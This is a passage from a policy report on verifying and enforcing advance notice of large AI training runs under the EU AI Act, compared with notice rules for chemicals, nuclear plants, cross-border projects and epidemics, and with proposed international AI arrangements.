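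### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's can look at training schedules, ask engineers about them and compare the answers with what the company told the authority. This could reveal a planned training run before it starts, and it requires no new hardware. The EU's AI Act doesn't require resident evaluators like those in the American SAFE AI Act draft, but the European AI Office has prepared a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

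A company may let evaluators test a finished model without showing them its plans for the next one. Evaluators may also have signed a contract that forbids them from telling the authority anything. To check compliance with notice duties, evaluators would only need to confirm the compute forecast and when the company made it, which exposes fewer secrets than a full safety evaluation.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

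Too many people work on a large model for its existence to stay secret inside a company. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including many suppliers and data-centre workers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and ready to use, but of uncertain reliability.

Employees' accounts are also the best way to test a company's claim that it did not foresee crossing the threshold. An engineer may remember that the company planned the extra training in March, even if the official approval is dated June. But the engineer may not know that a notice is missing or false, since notices are confidential and few employees see them. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check the declarations their employer makes about their work.

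They also worry that a company could watch its staff and block reports. They propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office the authority controls, for visits of equal length, so that managers couldn't tell who reported something. That would be excessive for notices alone, but an authority that already ran such a programme for more serious violations could add a question about compute.

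A determined company could restrict knowledge of a training run to a few loyal people. This will become easier as AI does more of the engineering, because fewer humans will know about each run.

### The EU's enforcement record

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

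These powers concern documents and models, so the AI Office can't simply send inspectors to count chips, and many of the largest clusters are outside the EU. Its best tool against a missing notice is probably a precise question, such as asking a company to list every model for which it has forecast more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with the date of each forecast and the related chip reservations. A company that had stayed silent would then have to disclose the model or give a false answer, and giving a false answer is a separate offence that is easier to prove.

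The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers and covered both the safety of the most advanced models and compliance with copyright and transparency rules. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. Neither account mentions questions about when a company had given notice under Article 52.

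The office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An employee who knows of an unreported training run can report it through the whistleblower tool.

No public case about a late or missing notice seems to have arisen by early December 2026. The EU's visible enforcement has concerned the summer's security incidents. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the EU's enforcement powers are only four months old and the AI Office could have settled a late notice informally. The biggest developers probably notify, since their models exceed 10^25 FLOP by so much that they would struggle to explain a missing notice.

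In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build its own capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

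The letter is right about the weakness. A provider that underreports its compute can avoid the notice, as well as the risk assessments and security measures that come with classification. The AI Office could begin verifying reports without new hardware. It could ask for the two estimates that Erben and colleagues proposed, request the cloud invoices or chip records that support them, and investigate when the figures disagree by more than the permitted error. A company could forge all of these, but it would have to make them consistent and persuade more people to lie.

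### When silence would pay

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is deciding whether to notify a month late, and would lose €50 million if rivals learned of the model a month earlier. The maximum fine is €600 million, but a regulator would be unlikely to impose it for one late form, so the table also shows a fine of €60 million. All these figures except the legal maximum are illustrative.

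| Chance of a fine | Expected fine at €600 million | Expected fine at €60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | €3 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €6 million |
| 25% | €150 million | €15 million |
| 50% | €300 million | €30 million |
| 90% | €540 million | €54 million |

If rivals were certain to learn of a notice, a company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever the chance of being fined was below about 8% for the maximum fine, or 83% for the smaller one. But notices go to the AI Office in confidence. If the chance of a leak is 10%, a month's silence is worth €5 million, and the break-even chances fall to about 0.8% and 8%. In this example, cutting the chance of a leak from 100% to 10% therefore encourages compliance as much as making fines ten times larger.

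The fine deters small companies less. At a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million. If notifying would end secrecy worth €50 million, even a certain fine wouldn't deter the company from staying silent. With a 10% chance that notifying led to a leak, the company would still gain by staying silent whenever the chance of a fine was below a third.

To impose a fine, the authority must also prove when the duty began. Suppose it has a 50% chance of noticing that the large company's notice seems late, but only a 20% chance of then proving that the company should have foreseen the crossing earlier. The chance of a fine is then 10%, so a €60 million fine has an expected cost of €6 million, only slightly more than the €5 million the company gains by staying silent. Raising the chance of proof to 80% would increase the expected cost to €24 million.

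Better power meters would do little to raise that chance, because they don't record what a company expected. It would be cheaper to require developers to keep every compute forecast for a large model, with its date and the approver's name. A company could still falsify the record, but it could no longer explain a late notice by saying it had never written down a forecast.

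## Notice of planned or expected dangers in other fields of law

Governments and companies in other fields have had to give notice of planned dangers for decades. Many of the rules tie notice to a calendar date, a shipment or a formal decision. This avoids the problem that makes Article 52 hard to enforce, which is having to establish when someone first knew that a model would cross a threshold. Some of the rules also make the notifier wait before going ahead.

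### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons but allows peaceful work with dangerous chemicals, which it sorts into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Governments send their notices to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The treaty text published by the OPCW sets these deadlines:

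| Planned activity | Notice due |
|---|---|
| New Schedule 1 facility, or a change to a declared one | 180 days before |
| Transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member state | 30 days before, from both states |
| Schedule 1 production in the coming year | 90 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 activity in the coming year | 60 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 activity added after that | 5 days before it starts |

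Plants that produce Schedule 3 chemicals have the same 60-day deadline. A state must declare a Schedule 2 plant if the plant exceeded a set quantity in any of the past three years, or if the state expects it to do so next year. The quantity is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The declaration names the plant, its owner and its location, and gives the expected amount, the periods of production and the purpose.

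The deadline falls around 1 November, so production planned for December of the following year is reported about 13 months ahead. If a company decides in June to start a new batch in July, five days' notice is enough. This short deadline lets states correct a forecast without having broken the rules. In its guidance, the UK government (2025) concedes that forecasting the coming year may be "an extremely difficult task for companies" and tells them to file again if their activity turns out substantially different.

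Companies report to their own government, which needs time to check and forward the information, so American rules set earlier deadlines than the treaty. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an exporter to tell the Commerce Department about a Schedule 1 transfer 45 days ahead (*15 C.F.R. Part 710*, 2006), 15 days before the treaty deadline. It also requires 200 days' notice of changes to a Schedule 1 facility (*15 C.F.R. Part 712*), 20 more than the treaty. Britain sent its Schedule 1 forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, 43 days early, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

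Most states meet the deadlines. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 37 of 39 states submitted their Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts for 2025 on time, as did 21 of 23 for Schedule 1. For 2026, 21 of the 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities were on time, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025).

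Reports on past activity are less often on time than forecasts. For 2023, only 68 of 88 states (77%) met the deadline. This is probably because the two sets of states differ. Many countries with small chemical industries have past activity to declare but no forecast to make, and the states that forecast on time mostly report past activity on time too. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states that met the November 2025 deadline for Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts, and at least 35 of them had also filed their reports on 2023 on time.

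Declarations submitted on time can still be inaccurate. In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 200 industrial sites and recommended that states add information to their declarations after 108 of the visits (OPCW, 2025). Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention. The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing states report, and it found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold in 2023. Many of these probably reflect poor record-keeping, since two customs services can easily classify or date a shipment differently. Reports matched much better for Schedule 1 transfers, which both states must notify individually and in advance. Both states had notified 28 of the 29 known transfers, though the comparison cannot detect transfers that both hid.

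The penalties for missing notices under the Chemical Weapons Convention are light. Under the *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspectors who find that a state changed a Schedule 1 facility without the required notice record the issue and ask the state to amend its declaration. They treat an activity missing from a forecast more leniently than one missing from a report on past activities, because the later report replaces the forecast. The treaty is stricter about new Schedule 1 facilities, which a state may not start operating until it has agreed with the OPCW how inspectors will work there.

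None of this exposes a government determined to cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its programme, then amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open.

### New chemicals in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that intends to make or import a chemical missing from the national inventory must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The notice covers the chemical's identity, expected volume, uses, workers' exposure, disposal and any safety data the company already has. The company doesn't have to run new tests first, so the EPA often has to judge a chemical from its structure and its similarity to other chemicals.

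Until 2016, a company could go ahead with a chemical if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Congress then changed the law so that the EPA must decide whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the company must wait for that decision even if it comes late. The EPA can restrict the chemical, require tests or ban it.

A waiting period gives the company a strong reason to file early. To start production on 1 September, it has to file by 3 June, and each day it delays the notice delays its sales by a day. Customers also have a reason to check, because the Act forbids them to use a chemical commercially if they know, or should know, that the supplier broke the notice rule. A company that makes a chemical without notice therefore has to hide this from buyers as well as the authorities. Nobody has a reliable count of how many chemicals are made this way.

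The drawback of these reviews is delay. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of them within 90 days. The companies had given their notice on time.

### Nuclear plants and Iran's return to an older rule

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. To plan its inspections, the agency needs to know how a plant works. Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, a detailed annex to each state's safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for providing this information.

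The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) describes the old and new rules on when a state must give the agency design information for a nuclear plant. Under the old rule, the state had to provide it no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, by which time it could have built most of the plant. The IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever is earlier, and send more as the design develops.

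Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003. On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, it told the IAEA that it would go back to the old one. The agency replied the next day that neither side could change the arrangements alone. Iran's decision soon hampered the agency's attempts to check the design of a heavy-water reactor at Arak, according to World Nuclear News' *UN deadline passes, Iran presses on*.

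On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about the plant. Inspectors who visited in October found it at an advanced stage of construction and designed for about 3,000 enrichment centrifuges.

Whether Iran's letter was early or late depends on which rule applied. Iran said it had begun the plant in the second half of 2007 and would start operating it in 2011. If nuclear material had arrived on 1 January 2011, the old rule would have required notice by 5 July 2010, so the letter would have been more than nine months early. Under the new rule, notice was due when Iran decided to build, so the letter was about two years late.

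The dates were disputed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Other governments alleged that design work on the plant had started in 2006. Either date would put the decision before Iran's attempted withdrawal, so Iran's later argument that it had reverted to the old rule would not cover it. But construction at a site doesn't prove that a government has decided to put an enrichment plant there. Iran said the site was one of several emergency centres it had prepared in case of attack, and that its nuclear organisation took over the site only in 2007. To test this, the agency asked to see the original drawings and interview the designers.

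The IAEA concluded that Iran had broken modified Code 3.1 even by Iran's own account, because the code still bound Iran in late 2007. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) reasoned the same way. According to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*, Iran answered that its parliament had never ratified the modified code, and one official later called it "merely a suggestion".

Iran's argument about ratification was weak, but the IAEA's legal adviser had doubts about how serious the breach was. The safeguards agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and for about two decades the agency had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting that standard. The adviser therefore found it hard to say that going back to that rule broke the agreement itself, as opposed to the subsidiary arrangements under it. By contrast, Iran's refusal to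 let inspectors check the Arak reactor was inconsistent with the agreement. The adviser added that a finding of "non-compliance" doesn't oblige the Board to take any particular action, though the Board can report a state to the Security Council.

In 2011, the IAEA Board of Governors reported Syria to the UN Security Council over a reactor it had built in secret at Dair Alzour. Israel had bombed the reactor in 2007. The Board found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to provide design information. The Security Council took no action.

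Iran resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls Iran the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the code. Iran has given the agency no early design information about several reactors it has publicly announced. It also made a substantial change related to highly enriched uranium at its Fordow plant without telling the agency beforehand. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes the agency's complaint and notes that the agency then inspected the plant more often.

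On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

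Acceptance of the modified code is almost universal, but the refusals and concealment involved the plants that worried other governments most. Late notice of one plant can also raise doubts about others. The IAEA said in 2009 that the late notice of Fordow left it less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants.

### Harm to a neighbouring country

A factory or power station near a border can pollute a neighbouring country that had no say in approving it. The Espoo Convention of 1991, whose members are mostly European, requires a government to notify neighbouring countries of certain large projects, such as nuclear reactors, refineries and large pulp mills, if they are likely to cause significant harm across the border. The government must notify them as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. This deadline is easy to check because public announcements are dated.

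The notice describes the project, its possible effects abroad and the decision the government has to make, and it gives a reasonable deadline for a reply. A neighbouring country that wants to take part can comment on the environmental assessment. The government must take those comments into account but may still approve the project.

A weakness of the Espoo Convention is that a government doesn't have to notify anyone if it believes its project will do no significant harm abroad. A neighbour that disagrees can ask for an inquiry by independent experts, as Romania did after Ukraine began digging a shipping canal through the Danube delta in 2004. The experts concluded in 2006 that significant harm to Romania was likely. In 2008, about four years after work began, the convention's members found Ukraine in breach and issued a caution.

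The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed a more general rule in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover any lawful activity that risks causing significant physical harm in another country. Before authorising such an activity, a country must assess the risk. If it finds a risk of significant harm, it must notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the available technical information. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to authorise the activity.

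A neighbouring state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can demand the information, and can ask the other state to suspend the activity during talks. The state planning the activity may withhold data vital to its national security or to industrial secrets. If the talks fail, it can go ahead after taking the neighbour's interests into account. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so there is no record of compliance to examine, though courts can draw on them as evidence of customary law.

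The International Court of Justice considered a similar duty to wait in the Pulp Mills case. Under a 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, a country planning works that might affect the River Uruguay, which they share, must first inform a joint commission. The commission has 30 days for a preliminary review. If it sees a risk of significant damage, the other country has 180 days to respond after notification. If that country objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate. The procedure can therefore take about 390 days, not counting the time spent passing documents between them.

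Uruguay gave environmental authorisation to two pulp mills, in 2003 and 2005, before informing the river commission it shares with Argentina. In its 2010 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must inform the commission once its plan is developed enough for a preliminary review, even if the full environmental assessment is unfinished. This is a useful way to define an early trigger because a court can check the planning documents to see whether they would have been enough for that review. It also stops a state from delaying notice until it has answered every technical question.

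The court ruled by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It also found, by 11 votes to 3, that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Argentina wanted one of the mills, which had been running since November 2007, to be dismantled. The court refused because it considered dismantling the wrong remedy for a breach of procedure alone. It held that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina and awarded no compensation.

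The reasoning is defensible, since the court had no proven harm to repair. But a government that reads the judgment will see that Uruguay faced few consequences for skipping the notice. Argentina lost its chance to influence the mill's location and design while they were still easy to change, and the judgment could not restore that chance.

### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations, which took their current form in 2005 and came into force in 2007, require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become an international emergency. A state decides by asking four questions:

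- Could the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two positive answers make the event notifiable. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, are notifiable in every case.

A state should assess urgent reports within 48 hours and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, so the WHO should hear about it within three days of the report reaching the national authorities. The state must keep sending details such as laboratory results, case numbers, deaths and control measures. The WHO can't fine a state that doesn't report, but it can use reports from other sources, ask the state to verify them and, if the state won't cooperate, share what it knows with other countries.

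Compliance with the 24-hour limit is almost impossible to measure from outside, because the period starts only when the state assesses the event. A government that takes three weeks to recognise an outbreak and then notifies the same afternoon has met the deadline. Researchers therefore usually measure the whole delay from the start of the outbreak. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (2010), Chan, Brewer and colleagues studied outbreaks that the WHO had verified. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement is large, but it began a decade before the regulations took effect, during years when the internet also made outbreaks much harder to hide.

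Individual cases show delays of different kinds. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but health officials didn't identify the disease until March 2014, so a faster notification rule would have helped little. With Covid-19, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public notice by Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours.

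Prompt notice can harm the country that gives it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the United States and EU countries had announced travel restrictions. The International Health Regulations ask states to justify such measures but can't stop them. Other governments will have noticed how quickly the restrictions followed the report.

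### Waiting periods compared

The rules differ most in what has to happen before the notifier can go ahead.

| Rule | Minimum wait | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| New Schedule 1 chemical facility | 180 days | Time and an inspection agreement |
| Schedule 1 chemical transfer | 30 days | Time alone |
| New chemical in the United States | Usually 90 days, extendable to 180 | The EPA's decision, even if late |
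| Nuclear plant, old rule | 180 days before material arrives | Time alone |
| Nuclear plant, modified Code 3.1 | None | No approval needed |
| Espoo Convention | No fixed period | A chance for the neighbour to take part |
| 2001 articles on transboundary harm | Up to six months | The neighbour's reply, or the end of the period |
| River Uruguay treaty | Up to about 390 days | No objection, agreement, or the end of talks |
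| International Health Regulations | None | Not applicable |

When a waiting period starts with the notice, anyone who intends to obey the rule has a reason to file early, because filing late delays their project. A duty without a waiting period, such as the one in Article 52 of the EU AI Act, has to rely on fines or goodwill. A waiting period also gives the recipient time to use the information. Modified Code 3.1 lets a state start digging as soon as it has given notice, but the IAEA still has far longer than 180 days, because notice is due at the decision stage and a nuclear plant takes years to build.

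A long wait can also tempt people to break the rule. Uruguay would have had to delay its mills for perhaps a year while Argentina looked for objections, whereas a 30-day wait for a small chemical shipment gives a laboratory little reason to cheat. Compliance also depends on who can enforce the wait. The EPA can act against a company under its jurisdiction, but Argentina could only ask a court, which declined in 2006 to order an interim halt to construction and took four more years to decide the case.

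### What went with early and truthful notice

Chemical forecasts have the best record of arriving on time. They are due on the same dates every year, so a missing form is easy to spot. Fixed dates can't fully explain the record, because reports on past chemical activity are also due on a fixed date each year and more of them arrive late. The number of states with activity to declare that filed on time fell from 69 for 2024 to 66 for 2025 (OPCW, 2026).

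How much a notice would disadvantage the notifier seems to matter at least as much. Iran provides an unusually direct comparison because the same government handled both its chemical and its nuclear notices. In the autumn of 2025, it met both OPCW deadlines for forecasts of its chemical activities in 2026, while refusing inspectors access to its bombed nuclear sites and still not applying modified Code 3.1. Lack of administrative skill can't explain the difference. A chemical forecast mostly concerns ordinary industry, whereas a nuclear declaration may identify a target, and Iran had explained Fordow in 2009 as a reserve in case its main enrichment plant came under attack. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had also spent two decades in a dispute over its nuclear programme and had none of comparable intensity over its chemical plants.

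Outside evidence also accompanied disclosure, though it often came late. Satellite images and other countries' intelligence exposed Fordow, and the public notice in Wuhan reached the WHO before China's formal reply. Where two parties report the same event, as with chemical transfers, the recipient can easily catch errors by comparing the two reports. This check doesn't prevent mistakes, as the 567 discrepancies show, but without it the OPCW would have known about few of them.

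The effect of penalties is harder to assess. States submit their chemical forecasts on time, even though a state that misses one is only asked to correct the omission. This suggests that states will comply without much threat of punishment when giving notice is routine and takes little effort. Weak penalties mattered more in the Pulp Mills case, where following the procedure would have delayed an investment that Uruguay wanted.

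These comparisons can't prove that any single feature produces early or honest notice. States choose which treaties to join, and they tend to accept strict duties that they expect to meet easily. The statistics also leave out successful concealment, so a system with poor detection can have an excellent record. It is easy to count how often states give notice on time, but whether they told the truth becomes known only after an inspection, a leak or, as in Syria, a change of government that gives inspectors a new chance to ask.

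A stronger test would compare the same states before and after a change to one rule. The 1992 revision of Code 3.1 comes closest, since it moved the trigger for notice from the arrival of nuclear material to the decision to build. But in the same decade the IAEA made more use of satellite images and other governments' intelligence, and from 1997 it offered states a new protocol with wider inspection rights. If states declared their plants earlier after 1992, any of these changes could have been the reason.

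## Whether these duties could become treaty obligations

A treaty binds states, not companies, so a developer would first have to tell its own government about a planned AI model, and that government would then tell an international body or the treaty's other parties. No treaty yet requires this. Governments proposed several international arrangements for AI after the hacks of summer 2026, but most of these cover incidents that have already happened.

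### From the developer to other states

A government can pass on only what it knows, so each party to a treaty would first need a domestic law requiring developers to notify it. The EU has such a law, but the United States has no federal one. American states can't join treaties, so California couldn't join in its place.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a state breaks the treaty when one of its companies hides a training run from it. It would if the treaty required each state to guarantee notice, even if officials did everything they could. The treaty could instead require states only to pass a suitable law and enforce it, but then a state could comply fully while other countries receive no notice. Few governments would accept blame for a fraud against themselves, so a promise to legislate and enforce seems more likely. The treaty could also require states to investigate when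 another state presents evidence of an unreported run.

Each additional office that handles a notice adds delay. Suppose a developer settles its plan three weeks before training and takes the full two weeks it has to notify its government, as in the EU. The government takes 15 days to check and forward the notice, the same margin that American rules leave for notices of nerve-agent shipments. An international body then takes a week to inform the other parties, who receive the notice 15 days after training starts.

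| Step | Time taken | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Developer settles its plan | – | 21 days before training |
| Developer notifies its government | 14 days | 7 days before training |
| Government forwards the notice | 15 days | Day 8 of training |
| International body informs other states | 7 days | Day 15 of training |

Even if everyone met their deadlines, other states would hear about the run two weeks after it began. By then, a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips would be almost half finished, and a run on 100,000 chips would have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Missed deadlines would lengthen the delay. If the developer, the government and the international body each met their deadline 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three would do so only 73% of the time.

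A treaty can avoid much of this delay by setting the notice deadline a fixed time before training starts, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for planned activities. Developers could also notify the government and the international body at the same time, but a government may want to remove sensitive details before anyone outside the country sees the notice.

Companies often train models in one country and have their headquarters in another. Suppose an American company splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between data centres in three other countries. Each host government sees only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied separately in each country would not trigger a notice in any of them. A duty on the company's home state would cover the whole run. If host and home states both had to report, an international body could compare their figures.

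### When the developer is a government

If a government trains a model itself, there is no company to fine, and the officials who check the notice work for the state that wrote it. Notice could arrive faster because the government is the developer, but other states would depend on their own intelligence gathering to discover a notice that was never sent.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office would almost certainly get no notice of a model that a company trained only for a defence ministry. A treaty with the same exclusion would be easy to evade, because pre-training a general-purpose model looks much the same whatever its later use. A government could call a training run military and let the company sell the model a year later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November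 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

States have agreed before to give notice of military work. The notice requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention cover government laboratories that make small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other, at least 24 hours ahead, the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch. Both sides benefited, because either might have mistaken a test for an attack. A government that announces a training run doesn't get this benefit, because its rival can't see the run begin and won't mistake it for an attack.

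Military training runs might therefore need a shorter notice that gives only the approximate compute and the quarter in which training will start. Other states could compare the reported compute with what they know about the country's chips. No AI law now requires governments to disclose even this much, and they might refuse.

### What governments have agreed or proposed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention becomes legally binding on the states that ratify it once five have done so. These states must assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, report periodically on their measures, and exchange relevant information. But the convention doesn't require them to tell anyone about a planned model or to report an incident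 within a fixed time. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, so it largely doesn't cover the months when advance notice would help.

The other official arrangements are not legally binding and mostly concern incidents. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes the channel in one sentence, which doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra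 and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI agent run by one country's armed forces broke into the other's computers, officials might not know which arrangement to use. Still, the incident channel connects the two countries that lead AI development, and none of the wider declarations includes both.

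In October, participants in talks hosted by President Macron supported faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November jointly promised to share alerts. The first to sign were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The Call sets no deadline for alerts. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power.

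At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, testing, "basic transparency requirements" and independent oversight of advanced models, and he wanted it within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports, but he did not specifically ask for notice of planned training. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the appeal.

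Finland and Norway came closer to proposing a body that could receive advance notices. In their September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not. By early November, about 30 countries backed what appears to be the same call, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

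A meeting held when a model crosses a capability threshold comes too late to serve as advance notice. Somebody must also tell the institution that the model has crossed the threshold, and the statement doesn't assign that duty. The statement separately calls for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with other G7 countries (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The proposed board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The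 Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty, and its members carry out its recommendations through their own national rules. If the new board followed the same model, it could recommend a standard notice form but couldn't oblige a country to adopt it.

The proposals to control training in advance come from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, so developers would have to disclose them before starting. A council initially made up of the United States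 and China would govern the agreement.

The MIRI draft would also ban concentrations of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation and the usual 16-bit speed, 16 such chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. The chip limit would therefore make the ban on the largest training runs quite hard to evade. It would be less effective at enforcing the approval rule, because someone could complete a run that needed approval on a small unmonitored cluster.

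An earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. No government has adopted either draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

| Arrangement or proposal | Notice before an event? | Notice after an event? | Legally binding? |
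|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No | No specific duty | Yes, on states that ratify it once it is in force |
| US-China incident channel | Not specified | Yes, with no stated deadline | No |
| Paris Call | No | Shared alerts | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | No, only a meeting when a threshold is crossed | Shared incident reports | No |
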